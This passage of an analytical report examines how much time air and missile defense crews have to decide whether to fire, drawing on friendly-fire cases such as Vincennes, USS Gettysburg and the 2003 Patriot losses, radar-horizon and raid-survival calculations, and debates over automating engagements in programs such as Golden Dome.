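Neither investigation has published how long the shooters had to decide. In both incidents, as in those involving Flight 752 and Gettysburg, the shooters were expecting an attack or had just experienced one. A real attack makes it more likely that the next unidentified track is hostile, but it also puts more friendly aircraft in the air, and crews may adjust for the first effect more than the second.

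### The cost of holding fire

The captain of USS Stark had an hour to judge whether the Iraqi fighter that attacked his ship in 1987 was a threat, but Iraq was not at war with the United States, and its aircraft often flew over the Gulf. A lookout alerted the crew to the fighter's missiles only seconds before the first one hit. The ship's Phalanx gun was on standby. Automatic mode would have removed the need for a last-second decision, though the ship's own structure may have blocked the gun's line of fire.

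Little more than a year later, Vincennes was operating in the same waters, and its crew knew that Stark had been hit after waiting to fire. Each captain faced a single aircraft whose intentions were unclear, and they made opposite mistakes. A rule that favored early fire would have helped Stark but made the Vincennes disaster more likely.

An attack drone killed three soldiers and wounded more than 40 at Tower 22, an American base in Jordan, on 28 January 2024. *Sensor-to-shooter is a decision, not a wire* (Gopalaswamy and Dant, 2026) describes the drone arriving as a friendly drone was returning, with nobody firing an interceptor, and treats this as a failure to tell the two apart. Some early reports suggested instead that the attacking drone had flown too low for radar to detect. If so, operators had no track to judge and no decision window.

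Gopalaswamy and Dant also describe a case with almost no time pressure. In December 2023, drones flew over Joint Base Langley-Eustis in Virginia on 17 consecutive nights. Base personnel detected the drones but could not determine what they were doing, and nobody had the authority to act. More time does not help an operator much without better evidence or the authority to act on it.

### Successful vetoes and missing records

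USS Sides is the clearest example of restraint, but no weapon on that ship was about to fire automatically. USS Gettysburg may provide two better examples. Its crew also targeted a third F/A-18 but did not shoot, perhaps because someone recognized the mistake or perhaps for another reason.

The second interceptor may also have missed because somebody intervened. Fox News reported in December 2024 that the Navy was looking into whether the cruiser's crew had switched off the missile's guidance. The Washington Times reports that the missile deactivated before impact. The jet's crew saw the missile's motor burn out before it passed them, but this does not show whether the guidance was cut, because an interceptor's motor normally burns out partway through the flight and the missile then coasts. If the cruiser's crew did cut the guidance, this would be a rare case of a veto after launch saving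 an aircraft.

Luck has also prevented at least one loss. According to a Business Insider article reposted by Ubirata Online, a German warship fired at an American MQ-9 drone in February 2024, but a radar malfunction kept the missiles from reaching it.

These few cases cannot show how often vetoes work. Suppose operators let five mistaken engagements go ahead. If they stopped no others, their success rate was zero, and if they stopped 45 others, it was 90%. The public record could look the same either way, because a mistaken shot at a friendly aircraft leaves wreckage, witnesses and an investigation, while an operator who notices that a track is climbing and declines to fire may leave only an entry in a computer log.

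Near misses can stay hidden even in a famous accident. Central Command's first statement about Gettysburg mentioned only the jet the ship had shot down. Reporters disclosed the second shot a few days later, and the investigation revealed the third targeted jet almost a year after the event. If both interceptors had missed, the public might never have heard of the incident.

Correct intercepts are a poor substitute for the missing records, because they gave the operator no mistake to stop. By late 2024 the Houthis had tried to attack Navy ships and aircraft more than 200 times. If the Navy had fired once at each of 200 real threats and at two friendly jets, about 1% of its targets would have been friendly, compared with 18% for Patriot in 2003. That rate would suggest that crews rarely shoot at the wrong target, but not how often operators veto mistaken shots. To measure that, a military would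 have to count the shots its crews rejected or aborted and check afterward what each track had been.

Records of failures to fire have a similar bias. An operator who ignores a hostile drone appears in an inquiry if the drone kills someone, but probably not if it crashes in the desert.

### Time, information, training or orders

| Case | Time available | Main reasons for the failure |
|---|---|---|
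| Tornado ZG710 | About 1 min to decide | Training to fire early; broad criteria; missing information |
| Iran Air 655 | About 3 min 40 s from the captain's awareness to his decision | Misread information during a gunfight |
| Flight 752 | 10 s claimed; about 48 s calculated | Misaligned radar; failed communications; firing without permission |
| USS Gettysburg | About 1 min between shots; almost 5 min without a hold-fire order | Faulty equipment; poor training; objections that nobody pressed |
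| USS Stark | 1 hour to judge the aircraft; seconds against the missiles | Misjudged intent, then lack of time |
| Tower 22 | Not public | Confusion with a friendly drone, or no detection |

Imagining an extra minute with everything else unchanged can help separate these causes. The extra time would probably have saved the Tornado, because the computer would have corrected its label. But the crew could have used more of the minute they already had, and their training discouraged them from doing so. An extra minute might have let the Tor operator reach his superiors, although his orders already told him to hold fire if he couldn't. It probably wouldn't have helped Vincennes, whose crew had been misreading the same track for minutes. After Gettysburg's first shot, almost five minutes passed without anyone giving the needed order.

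Time was a tighter limit for the Patriot director in the 2003 F/A-18 loss, because he could undo a launch he had not intended only while the interceptor was in flight. Time was also the limit for the crew of USS Stark once the missiles were in the air.

ARI's proposed five-second minimum would not have changed any of these outcomes. ARI would exempt time-critical defensive systems, and the Tor operator had ten seconds even by Hajizadeh's account.

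The mistaken shootdowns all involved aircraft, which are slower than most missiles and usually leave more time, so these cases provide little direct evidence about windows of ten seconds or less. Crews that let a bad shot go ahead when they had a minute to stop it would hardly have done better with ten seconds and the same ambiguous track. But a crew defending a ship against a sea-skimming missile can usually identify its target more easily, because friendly aircraft seldom fly toward a warship at missile speed a few meters above the water.

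## Are the seconds set by physics or by design and doctrine?

An operator's decision window is the threat's flight time minus the interceptor's flight time and the system's processing time. Some of these times depend on physics and the attacker's choices, and others on what the defending military bought, where it put its ships and batteries, and what it told its crews to do.

| Part of the window | Outside the defender's control | The defender's choice |
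|---|---|---|
| Speed of the threat | The attacker's choice of weapon | None |
| Detection range | The Earth's curvature and the height of the threat | Height of the radar, links to other radars, position of the ship or battery |
| Minimum range and speed of the interceptor | Limits of rocket motors and steering | Which interceptor to build or buy |
| Machine time | Clutter and jamming | How much evidence the computer needs before it treats a track as a threat |
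| Time for the human decision | How fast people can read a display and think | Firing doctrine, permission rules, training, shots held in reserve |

Different people make these choices, almost all of them before the crew comes on duty. A navy needs years to buy a radar aircraft, while a ship's officers can change an engagement doctrine before the next watch. Hawley traces the 2003 Patriot losses to decisions that developers, software engineers, trainers and commanders had made years earlier. *Machine Failing* (2024), a study of four military cases, likewise argues that flaws in acquisition and software development contributed to those losses and to the Vincennes shootdown.

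### Seeing the missile sooner

Against a sea-skimmer, a defender gains the most time by raising the radar. The distance to the horizon grows with the square root of the radar's height, so a taller mast helps only a little. Doubling the height from 20 m to 40 m extends the horizon against a missile at 5 m from 27.6 km to about 35 km, which adds 8 seconds if the missile flies at 900 m/s. An aircraft can carry a radar far higher than any mast. At 8,000 m, the horizon against the same missile is

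4.12(√8,000 + √5) ≈ 378 km

The missile covers 27.6 km in about half a minute and 378 km in about seven minutes. The decision window grows from 20 seconds to 409, assuming the same interceptor and machine time as in the earlier example. Even if the attacker doubled the missile's speed to 1,800 m/s, the crew would have more than three minutes to decide.

These figures are upper limits because they assume that the radar can distinguish a small missile from sea echoes at that distance, and that the attacker fired from that far away. A missile launched from 100 km away at 900 m/s is in the air for less than two minutes, however good the radar is.

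The ship also has to receive the aircraft's data quickly enough, and with enough precision, to fire using that data. The US Navy sends such data through the Cooperative Engagement Capability, a network that combines radar measurements from ships and aircraft. The Naval Sea Systems Command briefing *Cooperative Engagement Capability* lists among the network's benefits engaging targets that a ship's own sensors cannot detect. According to the Federation of American Scientists, an airborne radar on the network can also detect targets over land that hills would hide from a ship.

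The idea is decades old. *Mountain Top* (1997) describes Army and Navy tests of cruise missile defense beyond the horizon, and a plan for networked aircraft to provide the radar for interceptors launched from ships and land. Military & Aerospace Electronics' *Raytheon's JLENS defeats antiship cruise missile in tests* (2012) reports a 2012 test in which a radar built for a moored balloon tracked a stand-in for an anti-ship missile. Sailors fired an interceptor using that track, and the interceptor later found the target with its own radar. U.S. Naval Institute's *Naval Systems* (2007) gives the balloon's altitude as about 15,000 feet. At that height, the radar's horizon against a sea-skimming missile is about 288 km, a distance that takes the missile more than five minutes to cover at 900 m/s.

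So a defender can lengthen the 20-second window, but this takes money and effort. Aircraft have to land and refuel, so continuous cover takes several. An attacker can try to shoot them down, and a balloon moored on land cannot follow a fleet.

Sensors and networks also fail. When USS Gettysburg fired at two American jets in December 2024, a radar aircraft was overhead, but The War Zone reports that its radar was having problems. Marine Corps Times' *Five minutes of chaos* (2025) adds that the Link 16 data network had been down for about three hours earlier that evening. When shared data is missing or wrong, a crew that expects it may be worse off than one that never relied on it.

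Ballistic missiles climb above the horizon soon after launch, so the radar's power matters more than its height. *Digital Array Radar for Ballistic Missile Defense and Counter-Stealth Systems Analysis* (Bacchus, Barford and colleagues, 2006) estimated how much more time a crew would have to evaluate a missile if its ship had a new radar with a range of 2,000 km. In its model, the ship's existing weapon radar can find a missile at 300 km by itself, or at 748 km if the new radar directs its search. The new radar added up to 28 seconds for a short-range missile, 96 for a medium-range one and 182 for an intermediate-range one.

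The 28-second gain is probably too low. The model assumes every missile flies at 7.5 km/s from launch. Ignoring air resistance and the Earth's curvature, a missile needs a speed of only about √(gR), or 3.1 km/s, to travel 1,000 km. Times in the model are inversely proportional to speed, so at 3.1 km/s the gain would be about 67 seconds. The model also covers only the first quarter of the flight, because its designers wanted to hit missiles while their engines were still burning, so it provides little information about a Patriot crew waiting near the target.

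In a second simulation by Bacchus and colleagues, help from the new radar cut the ship's own process, including permission to launch, from 10.9 seconds to 9.1. The radar speeds up these steps only a little, so it helps mainly by letting the ship start them earlier.

### Where the ship, the battery and the aircraft are

Bath (2024) distinguishes self-defense, in which the ship that fires is also the one under attack, from area defense, in which the ship protects something else. Area defense can give a crew more time. A destroyer stationed 30 km ahead of a carrier, in the direction of the threat, detects a missile 30 km farther out than the carrier could, which adds about 33 seconds if the missile is flying at 900 m/s. But the destroyer then has to hit a missile flying past it, which is harder than hitting one coming straight at it.

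The time available also depends on the ship's distance from the launcher. If a ship sails 20 km from a hostile coast, a 900 m/s missile can reach it in 22 seconds. At 100 km the flight takes 111 seconds, but a mast radar cannot detect the missile for the first 72 km, so the ship gains little warning time from the greater distance unless it also has a higher radar. A ship escorting merchant vessels through a strait may have no choice about its distance from the coast.

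Planners can sometimes keep friendly aircraft away from a battery, so its crew never has to decide whether to fire on them. The Ministry of Defence summary of the Tornado inquiry notes that the jet followed the published procedures for its return. If the people who wrote those procedures had considered the Patriot batteries' locations and range, the jet might have taken a different route.

### The price of waiting

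A slow decision can cost a ship one of its shots. Prengaman and colleagues measure a ship's defense by PRA, the probability of raid annihilation, which is the chance of defeating every missile in an attack:

PRA = (Pdef)^N, where Pdef = 1 − (1 − Pe)^M

Here N is the number of missiles, M is the number of times the ship engages each one, and Pe is the chance that one engagement succeeds. If Pe is 0.8 and the ship engages each of four missiles three times, Pdef is 0.992 and PRA is about 0.97. If the crew's delay leaves time for only two engagements per missile, Pdef falls to 0.96 and PRA to 0.85, so the chance that at least one missile gets through rises from 3% to 15%. Against eight missiles, it rises from 6% to 28%.

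This is a strong argument for firing early only when the delay means one fewer shot. The next table combines the equation with the decision windows for a single missile. It uses the earlier assumptions, including 3 seconds to check the result of each shot before firing again.

| Successive shots per missile | Chance of stopping all four missiles | Window at 300 m/s, ship's radar | Window at 900 m/s, ship's radar | Window at 900 m/s, airborne radar |
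|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 41% | 77 s | 20 s | 409 s |
| 2 | 85% | 70 s | 10 s | 399 s |
| 3 | 97% | 61 s | Not possible | 378 s |

Against one subsonic missile, a crew can deliberate for a minute and still have time for three shots. Against the supersonic missile, the ship's own radar does not give enough warning for three successive shots, even if the crew decides instantly, so the ship has to fire several interceptors together or rely on guns and decoys for its later attempts. With an airborne radar, the crew can take six minutes and still have time for all three shots.

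The choice of interceptor also matters. If the interceptor's mean speed doubled to 1,800 m/s, a crew using only the ship's radar could fire three times at the supersonic missile and would have about 6 seconds to decide.

The equation probably overstates the value of the third shot because it treats each engagement as independent. If the first interceptor missed because the missile was jamming the radar, the next two may miss for the same reason.

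Decoys can recover part of the loss. If the ship launches a decoy that works 60% of the time and then has only two shots at each missile, Pdef is 1 − 0.4 × 0.2², or 0.984, and PRA against four missiles is about 0.94. A decoy launched by mistake does far less harm than an interceptor fired at a friendly jet, so a ship could release decoys automatically while an officer decides whether to fire an interceptor. The sample doctrine that Prengaman and colleagues print does the opposite, allowing the missile and gun to fire automatically but requiring human approval for the decoys. It only illustrates the format, but it shows that a ship can set the level of automation separately for each weapon.

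### How doctrine and training use up the time

The same sample doctrine shows how officers control the time the system takes to fire. It allows automatic missile fire at a track whose identity is still unknown if the track is moving at 500 knots (257 m/s) or more, a speed a fast friendly jet could reach. Officers also choose between a "Normal" and a "Sensitive" response. On the sensitive setting, the system acts on weaker evidence, so it can fire sooner but is slightly more likely to fire at nothing. In automatic mode, that setting also leaves less time for anyone to veto the shot.

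Training can shorten the window further. The Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado had about a minute to decide, but their training encouraged them not to use that time.

Crews also spend some of the time catching up with events. According to an Army briefing quoted in Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003), Patriot officers had trained mainly on ballistic missiles for 12 years, and some of the skills they needed to follow all the traffic around them had atrophied. Major General Michael Vane, who commanded the Army's air defense center, described the job to Hawley as "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic." A crew that has lost track of nearby friendly aircraft must spend part of that minute locating them.

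The Defense Science Board (2005) judged that Patriot's operating philosophy was a poor match for the war in Iraq. Patriot's largely automatic protocol was suited to heavy missile attacks, but in 30 days the batteries engaged nine ballistic missiles while coalition aircraft flew some 41,000 sorties.

The ratio shows why checking was worthwhile, but a ballistic missile arrives just as fast alone as in a salvo of twenty. The board judged eight of the nine missile engagements successful and the ninth probably so, which counts in favor of the fast protocol. Its criticism is therefore most persuasive for tracks that might be aircraft, such as the Tornado, because the crew had a reason to check those and some time to do it.

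Rules of engagement can also shorten the window by forbidding an early shot. Suppose a ship may not fire at an aircraft until the aircraft attacks. The crew might watch the aircraft for half an hour and then have to stop a missile. If the aircraft releases the missile from 20 km away, the crew has about 52 seconds to decide at a missile speed of 300 m/s and about 12 seconds at 900 m/s. The rule causes this short window, but it also protects innocent aircraft and makes the decision easier, because the pilot has shown what he intends.

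### The 2003 change of authority

Getting permission to fire can take up the whole engagement window. The Air Force had operational control of the Patriot units and, after the F/A-18 loss, withdrew their authority to fire in self-defense.

The change reduced the crew's time to act without altering the speed of ballistic missiles or the performance of radars. Suppose the request and answer take 30 seconds. A crew with four minutes to engage an approaching aircraft still has three and a half. But if the crew has only 19 seconds to engage a ballistic missile, as in the earlier example with one minute's warning, the answer comes 11 seconds too late. The same rule therefore makes little difference against aircraft but may prevent any defense against ballistic missiles.

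After two friendly-fire losses, the Air Force had a reason to accept that risk, and the restriction did little harm because no more ballistic missiles came. A narrower rule could have required permission only for firing at aircraft and suspected anti-radiation missiles. It would have covered the Tornado but not the F/A-18, which the computer had reported as a ballistic missile.

### Patriot and Aegis

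The Army and the Navy have operated similar systems differently. CSET compares the modes of Patriot and Aegis and finds them nearly identical. In both, a crew can identify tracks by hand or leave it to the computer, and can set the system to fire only with their approval or to fire unless they veto it.

Army guidance from 2002 made automatic engagement the default for Patriot, while the Navy preferred human decisions. The Navy assigned several trained sailors to identify each track. They could do this by hand even when the weapon was in an automatic mode, and a 1991 training manual warned them that the transponder-query equipment might be faulty.

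This comparison is good evidence that the technology does not dictate how much a crew takes part, but weaker evidence that the Army could simply have copied the Navy. By 2002 Patriot's main task was to stop ballistic missiles, and the Army guidance cited the very limited time for deciding about them. Aegis crews dealt with many more aircraft, which usually leave more time. A battery also has fewer people than a cruiser to examine a track.

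The Navy's approach did not prevent the Vincennes or Gettysburg shootdowns either. On the Vincennes, Aegis had the right information and the crew misread it. The 1991 manual also told crews that if time was short and they could not get a correct transponder reply, "we must assume that the contact is an enemy." Sailors may have made more decisions than Patriot crews did, but under that instruction their doubts counted in favor of firing once time ran out.

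### Firing first and deciding in flight

A crew that can abort an interceptor in flight can keep deciding after launch. Brookings' *Understanding the errors introduced by military AI applications* explains that a Patriot missile flies toward a calculated intercept point, which the battery can change by radio. Near the target, the missile's own radar takes over tracking.

In the earlier ballistic missile example, the crew had 19 seconds before the last useful launch, and the interceptor then flew for 20. If the crew can abort until just before impact, it has nearly 40 seconds in all. It can also fire at the start of the window, which protects its chance of a second shot, and keep checking while the interceptor is in the air.

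This method adds the least time at short range, where crews need it most. An interceptor that hits a sea-skimmer 2 km from the ship flies for only about 2 seconds. The Rolling Airframe Missile guides itself after launch, so its crew gets no extra time. Even on a longer flight, the crew must notice the mistake and get an order to the interceptor before it reaches its target.

New evidence may also come too late. In the F/A-18 case, the interceptor found the jet only near the end of its flight, so an operator would have had almost no time to check which aircraft was in danger.

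Aborting in flight also changes what happens if the crew does nothing. When a crew fires early to gain time to think, the intercept no longer needs its approval and goes ahead unless the crew vetoes it, so a crew that freezes may shoot down a friendly aircraft.

Crews can also abort by mistake. In a June 2017 test, a sailor marked an incoming ballistic missile target as friendly, and the interceptor destroyed itself, according to CSIS's *Sailor Error Responsible for Failed Intercept Test*. Suppose crews wrongly abort 5% of good shots. Pe then falls from 0.8 to 0.76, and the chance of stopping all four missiles with three shots each falls from 0.97 to about 0.95, still much better than the 0.85 chance without the third shot. If a crew can reliably abort its interceptors, firing on time and continuing to check the target is safer for the ship than waiting, though not necessarily safer for a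 friendly pilot.

### Windows that stay short

Some windows would stay short even with better equipment. If a radar detected the mortar shell in the earlier example at the moment of firing, the operator's window would grow only from 12 seconds to 17. No radar can track a weapon before it leaves the launcher, so rockets fired from nearby also leave little time.

A missile fired at a ship from a nearby coast, boat or aircraft presents a similar problem. Commanders can lengthen the window by keeping the ship farther away, but in a narrow sea they may have to accept the risk or give up the mission.

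For short-range ballistic missiles, the time available depends partly on physics and partly on design and doctrine. A stronger radar or an early launch warning gives the crew more time to establish that an attack is real and where it came from, though it does not let a short-range interceptor reach the missile any sooner. The crew may be able to decide in advance to fire, but it will still have little time to aim and launch.

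The boost phase of an intercontinental missile sets the clearest limit on decision time. The American Physical Society estimates that waiting 30 seconds before firing would more than double the number of orbiting interceptors needed against solid-fueled North Korean missiles. The wait is physically possible, but hardly any government would pay for the extra interceptors.

Against supersonic sea-skimmers, by contrast, one radar aircraft can lengthen the window for every ship on its network. A lone frigate without such cover has about 20 seconds, or 10 if its crew wants time for a second shot. The crew cannot change that during the attack, though a better-equipped fleet facing the same missile would have minutes.

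## Does time pressure explain why militaries hand engagements to machines?

Officers and engineers usually attribute automatic fire to a shortage of time. They describe a cycle in which a faster or lower-flying missile shortens the decision window, so a crew working by hand reacts too late and loses its ship. Engineers then find the slowest human step in the engagement and give it to a computer in the next system. Attackers respond with missiles that fly faster or arrive in larger numbers, and the window shrinks again. In this account, each change is a sensible response to the last attack, and after several rounds the operator has only a veto, even if nobody wanted to remove humans.

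If militaries automate engagements only because of time pressure, one that insists on human approval will sometimes lose ships because of the delay. But if militaries also automate for convenience or to save money, some of them could restore human approval without losing much protection.

### From Eilat to the Ship Self-Defense System

Militaries automated aiming calculations long before they automated firing. Bode and Watts describe the Mark 14 gunsight, which the US Navy introduced during the Second World War. It corrected for the distance a plane would travel before the shells arrived, while the gunner still followed the plane and decided when to shoot.

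Whitely traces modern ship defense to three attacks. Soviet-made Styx missiles sank the Israeli destroyer Eilat in 1967, a French-made Exocet sank the British warship HMS Sheffield in the Falklands War of 1982, and Exocets nearly sank USS Stark in 1987. In 1969 the U.S. Navy put the Sparrow, a fighter aircraft's missile, on its ships, but a sailor had to steer the tracking radar by hand. Phalanx, which entered service in the early 1980s, did not need a sailor to do this.

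After the attack on USS Stark, engineers turned to the decision to fire. Whitely concludes from the attack that a ship needs an instant response even when its country is not at war. In 1993, after only 20 months of preparation, engineers tested the Quick Reaction Combat Capability on the amphibious ship USS Whidbey Island. The system combined tracks from a search radar, an infrared sensor and Phalanx's own radar, and let the tactical action officer choose the doctrine under which the ship's weapons would engage. The trial led the Navy to start the Ship Self-Defense System program.

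This history broadly fits the cycle, but some details do not. Whitely says the losses of Eilat and Sheffield prompted both Phalanx and the Rolling Airframe Missile. But work on the missile began in 1974, and Phalanx was also well advanced before Sheffield sank, so the loss of Sheffield cannot have inspired either design, though it may have hurried the purchases.

The missiles that hit these three ships flew slightly slower than sound, like the one in the earlier sea-skimmer example, which leaves a crew about 77 seconds to decide if radar detects it at the horizon. Stark's crew had only seconds because nobody noticed the missiles until a lookout saw them. Such a crew first needs earlier detection, which a computer can provide without also deciding to fire. The attack on Stark is therefore better evidence for automatic detection than for automatic fire. The ship's Phalanx could already fire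 automatically, but the crew had not switched that mode on.

### Milliseconds for aiming, seconds for deciding

The engineers' case is clearest in CSIS's *Maritime Security Dialogue*, an interview with Rear Admiral Tom Druggan, who ran the Aegis sea-based missile defense program. Druggan reads out the design principles from a 1973 briefing by Wayne Meyer, the officer who led the development of Aegis. One is reaction time, which Druggan says "leads to some level of automation."

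Druggan's examples concern delays of milliseconds. By the time a target appears on a screen, it has already moved, so the computer has to predict where it will be when the interceptor arrives. A missile flying at 900 m/s travels 90 m in a tenth of a second, many times its own length. No human could make these corrections quickly enough, so time pressure fully explains why computers do the tracking and guidance.

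An officer approves each engagement once, which takes seconds rather than milliseconds, and the computer can keep updating the aim in the meantime. If the officer takes 15 seconds, the incoming missile gets closer and the defense may lose a second shot, but the first shot is aimed just as well. The term "reaction time" covers delays in both aiming and approval, so it is easy to confuse an argument for automatic tracking with one for automatic fire.

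Speed alone justifies removing human approval only when the decision window is shorter than the time a person needs to decide. The window is that short for the supersonic sea-skimmer detected at 18.5 km and for a gun firing in the last kilometer or two, but not for most aircraft and drones or for a subsonic missile detected at the horizon.

### Speed and numbers

The Navy built Aegis to deal with numbers as well as speed. According to Druggan, planners expected Soviet warships and bombers to fire many anti-ship missiles almost simultaneously at an aircraft carrier and its escorts. The Navy knew, partly from failures in live-fire tests in the 1960s, that its existing weapons could not cope with such a raid. Meyer's principles list firepower separately from reaction time, and Druggan insists that engineers should ask what a ship can do against a raid rather than a single missile.

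A simple model shows why the difference matters. Suppose N missiles arrive together, each leaving the same decision window W. An operator needs t seconds for each decision, and c operators work side by side. They can decide about every missile if

N ≤ c × ⌊W/t⌋

where the brackets mean rounding down to a whole number. With the 60-second window and 10-second decisions of the earlier raid example, one operator can handle 6 missiles and four operators can handle 24. If the window is only 8 seconds, W/t rounds down to zero, and no number of operators is enough.

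So adding people can help a military handle large numbers of missiles, but not extremely fast ones. The model overstates what a human crew can do, because real operators also have to avoid shooting at the same missile while leaving another alone. There are more than 3.6 million ways to assign ten interceptors to ten missiles, one each, and a computer can compare them far faster than a crew. But even when a computer chooses the assignments, an officer can still accept or reject the whole plan before any interceptors launch.

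Staffing and cost partly explain why a military uses automatic fire against a raid that more operators could have handled. A Patriot control station has room for only two to four people. The Army could have designed a larger one, but would then have had to train more crew and move a bigger vehicle around the battlefield.

A military that buys a faster system often gets one that can handle more targets too. Bode and Watts name both pressures, time and the number of targets, as a main reason for adding autonomy. The Russian S-400 can reportedly react in 9 to 10 seconds and engage up to 36 targets at once. An upgrade to the Goalkeeper gun is said to have helped it detect targets and switch between them faster. It is therefore hard to tell from the technical specifications of such systems which pressure mattered more to the buyer.

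Whitely lists higher speed, denser raids, better maneuvering and smarter jamming among the trends in anti-ship missiles. Maneuvering and jamming can shorten the engagement window without making a missile any faster, because the computer needs longer to establish a reliable track.

Switching to a cheaper weapon can leave less time for human approval, even when the targets are no faster. Gopalaswamy and Dant write that American warships in the Red Sea shot down Houthi drones with interceptors that cost a hundred times as much as their targets. Lasers are expected to cost less per shot, but a laser can engage only one target at a time and has to stay on it for several seconds. If each drone takes 5 seconds to destroy, a laser can destroy 12 in a minute. If the laser also has to wait 3 seconds for an operator to approve each shot, the total falls to 7.

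### What Patriot inherited

A systems engineer at Patriot's main contractor told Hawley that the company had adapted the logic for Patriot's automatic mode from Safeguard. Safeguard was the first operational American defense against ballistic missiles and was deployed briefly in the 1970s.

Safeguard was meant to stop nuclear warheads at the edge of space. Once someone gave permission to begin, the computer mostly ran the battle. Hawley considers this reasonable because commanders in a nuclear war would have accepted a high risk of mistakes, and the system faced less clutter. Patriot operates at lower altitudes, among friendly aircraft, and has many more chances to misclassify a track. Hawley writes that the Army did not fully understand this difference.

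According to Hawley, Patriot's designers included the automatic mode because it was available from Safeguard and might be useful in some Cold War situations. The dates support his account, since the Army fielded Patriot in 1984 but the upgrades that gave it a limited ability to intercept ballistic missiles began only in 1988. The speed of ballistic missiles therefore cannot be why the first version had an automatic mode, although it is now the standard justification for having one.

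The number of incoming missiles may also have played a part. Later in the same report, Hawley says the need to survive a saturation attack "in a sense" led to the mode. The two explanations are compatible, since designers worried about mass attacks would have had good reason to reuse software written to handle them. But the Safeguard story rests on one engineer's answer to Hawley, and the original requirements documents would be better evidence.

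Speed explains more about how the Army later used the mode, starting with the Scuds of 1991. In 1992, when the Army's confidence in Patriot was high, Hawley warned in a paper about the dangers of automated air defense, but he could not persuade the people who developed the system and its training. The Army then put less experienced crews on Patriot and trained them less. After the 2003 shootdowns, one of the Army's investigators told Hawley that he had predicted all of it in the 1992 paper.

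Hawley is not a neutral witness, since the losses vindicated him. He also does not say that the Army adopted automatic mode to save on crews. The cuts may have followed from confidence in the machine, consistent with what he calls the common myth that more automated systems need less human expertise.

Small crews are weak evidence that militaries automate engagements to save labor. In the CSIS interview, the moderator points out that Aegis Ashore, a land version of the ship system, needs far fewer people than a ship. The site in Romania has about 33 sailors at a time, divided into three watches, compared with about 300 on a destroyer. Druggan replies that the sailors in Romania have no engines, torpedoes or helicopters to look after. Most of the additional sailors on a destroyer have no part in deciding whether to fire an interceptor.

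### A self-fulfilling prophecy?

Bode and Watts suspect that talk of time pressure helps create that pressure. They argue that the stated need for faster reactions has produced the push for automation "much in the way of a self-fulfilling prophecy." They cite Vice Admiral Jon Hill, then director of the US Missile Defense Agency, who said in 2019 that at today's speeds "there's no other answer" than to use artificial intelligence. They reject the assumption that further automation is inevitable.

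The belief that crews are too slow to approve shots could become true if militaries act on it, because automation gives crews less practice. Hawley notes that operators who mostly monitor a machine lose practice, notice problems later and take longer to step back in. Suppose a practiced crew needs 15 seconds to judge a track, and a crew that has spent years monitoring needs 25. If the window is 20 seconds, only the practiced crew can approve its own shots. A commander who sees only the second crew will conclude that automatic fire is unavoidable, although earlier automation made the crew slow.

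Automated defenses could also create the time pressure used to justify them if attackers respond by building faster missiles. This is less convincing as a criticism of automatic fire, because an attacker wants better missiles whenever the old ones no longer get through, whether a computer or an officer launched the interceptors. Automatic fire adds to that incentive only to the extent that it stops missiles that would have got through if a person had to approve each launch.

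The engineers reply that the threat came first. The Styx entered service in 1960, years before any ship had Phalanx to stop it. Druggan says that work on Aegis always starts with an assessment of the threat. He adds that the United States studied hypersonic flight in the 1960s and 1970s without turning it into a weapon, and that other countries have since done so. Those missiles would be no slower if the United States had kept requiring officers to approve every shot.

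This reply counters any suggestion that defenders invented the problem, but it doesn't show that automatic fire was the only solution. A radar aircraft can give the crew more time, for example. Bode and Watts also describe an infrared camera added to the French Crotale, one of the systems with a six-second reaction time. Its maker, Thales, says the camera lets operators tell a dangerous aircraft from a toy drone, which they can't do from a radar symbol. Such equipment costs money and doesn't help in every case, but designers can also respond to time pressure by helping the operator.

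Hill's remark was also about artificial intelligence in general, so he may have meant sorting tracks rather than launching interceptors. To establish their claim, Bode and Watts would need cases in which officials had a workable slower option and rejected it because they believed automation was inevitable. Their catalogue of 28 systems documents growing automation, but not why each buyer wanted it.

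### Golden Dome

Golden Dome, the planned missile shield for the United States, has revived the argument from time pressure. Lisa Porter, a former senior Pentagon technology official, thinks that massed and hypersonic attacks leave so little time that the control system must make decisions without human input (Sherman, 2025, *Golden Dome requires fully autonomous battle management, former DOD official says*).

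Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer, made a similar case in March 2026. In his scenario, reported in SecurityWeek's *Pentagon’s Chief Tech Officer Says He Clashed With AI Company Anthropic*, the United States has 90 seconds to respond to a Chinese hypersonic missile. He said that a human might not be able to pick out the target by eye, and that automatic fire would carry little risk because it would happen in space.

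Only the 90 seconds is an argument about time, and Michael did not specify what that period covers. If the interceptor needs 60 of those seconds to reach the missile and the machine needs 6, the operator has 24, which is marginal for checking a target. If the interceptor needs all 90, the operator has none. The target would still be hard to see if the operator had ten minutes to decide, which is a reason for better sensors and software. The low risk in space is a reason to tolerate mistakes, though a rocket that looks like a weapon could be carrying a satellite or a crew.

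Michael also told the media company Pirate Wires that it would be impractical to station people in space to see, target and shoot the missile within 90 seconds. But an officer on the ground could approve a shot with little delay from the link itself, because a radio signal relayed by a satellite 36,000 km up takes about a quarter of a second to travel up and back down.

Michael used these examples in a dispute with Anthropic, an AI company that refused to let the military use its models in fully autonomous weapons. By his account, the company offered exceptions for the hypersonic missile and for a drone swarm, but he turned them down because he could not predict every use the military might want over the next 20 years. The Pentagon insisted on permission for all lawful uses. Anthropic has disputed parts of his version. If his account is right, time pressure in missile defense could justify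 the exceptions but not the broader permission he wanted.

Another of Michael's examples has little to do with speed. He asked who could object to a laser that automatically shoots down drones while soldiers sleep at their base. A guard often has enough time to decide whether to shoot down a drone, but without automation someone has to stay awake and alert all night. Automation saves staff and avoids lapses in attention, which may be good reasons for using it.

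General Michael Guetlein, who runs Golden Dome, took a more gradual position on September 14, 2026. According to Gopalaswamy and Dant, he said that control can be "100% human-in-the-loop" in peacetime and move toward more automation "as the threat accelerates."

Missile speed alone cannot explain his plan, because a missile takes just as long to arrive in peacetime as in war. The American Physical Society estimates that a 30-second wait for approval would more than double the fleet of orbiting interceptors needed against North Korea's solid-fueled missiles. If people approve every shot in peacetime, the United States must either pay for the larger fleet or accept that the interceptors may miss a surprise launch and leave it to later defenses.

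In wartime, more missiles may arrive at once, and a warning is more likely to be real. A human check is therefore more useful in peacetime, when most large rockets are carrying satellites or flying tests, than during a mass attack, when a slow check does more harm. Guetlein's plan makes better sense as a response to these changes than to faster missiles.

Gopalaswamy and Dant support machine-speed decisions mainly because they expect hundreds of launches in a large attack, with several interceptors able to reach each missile. If 300 missiles each need a 10-second decision within 90 seconds, 34 operators working in parallel could in principle make them all. But each choice would change which interceptors were left for the others, so the operators could not work independently. A computer would have to coordinate the plan, even if a person approved it.

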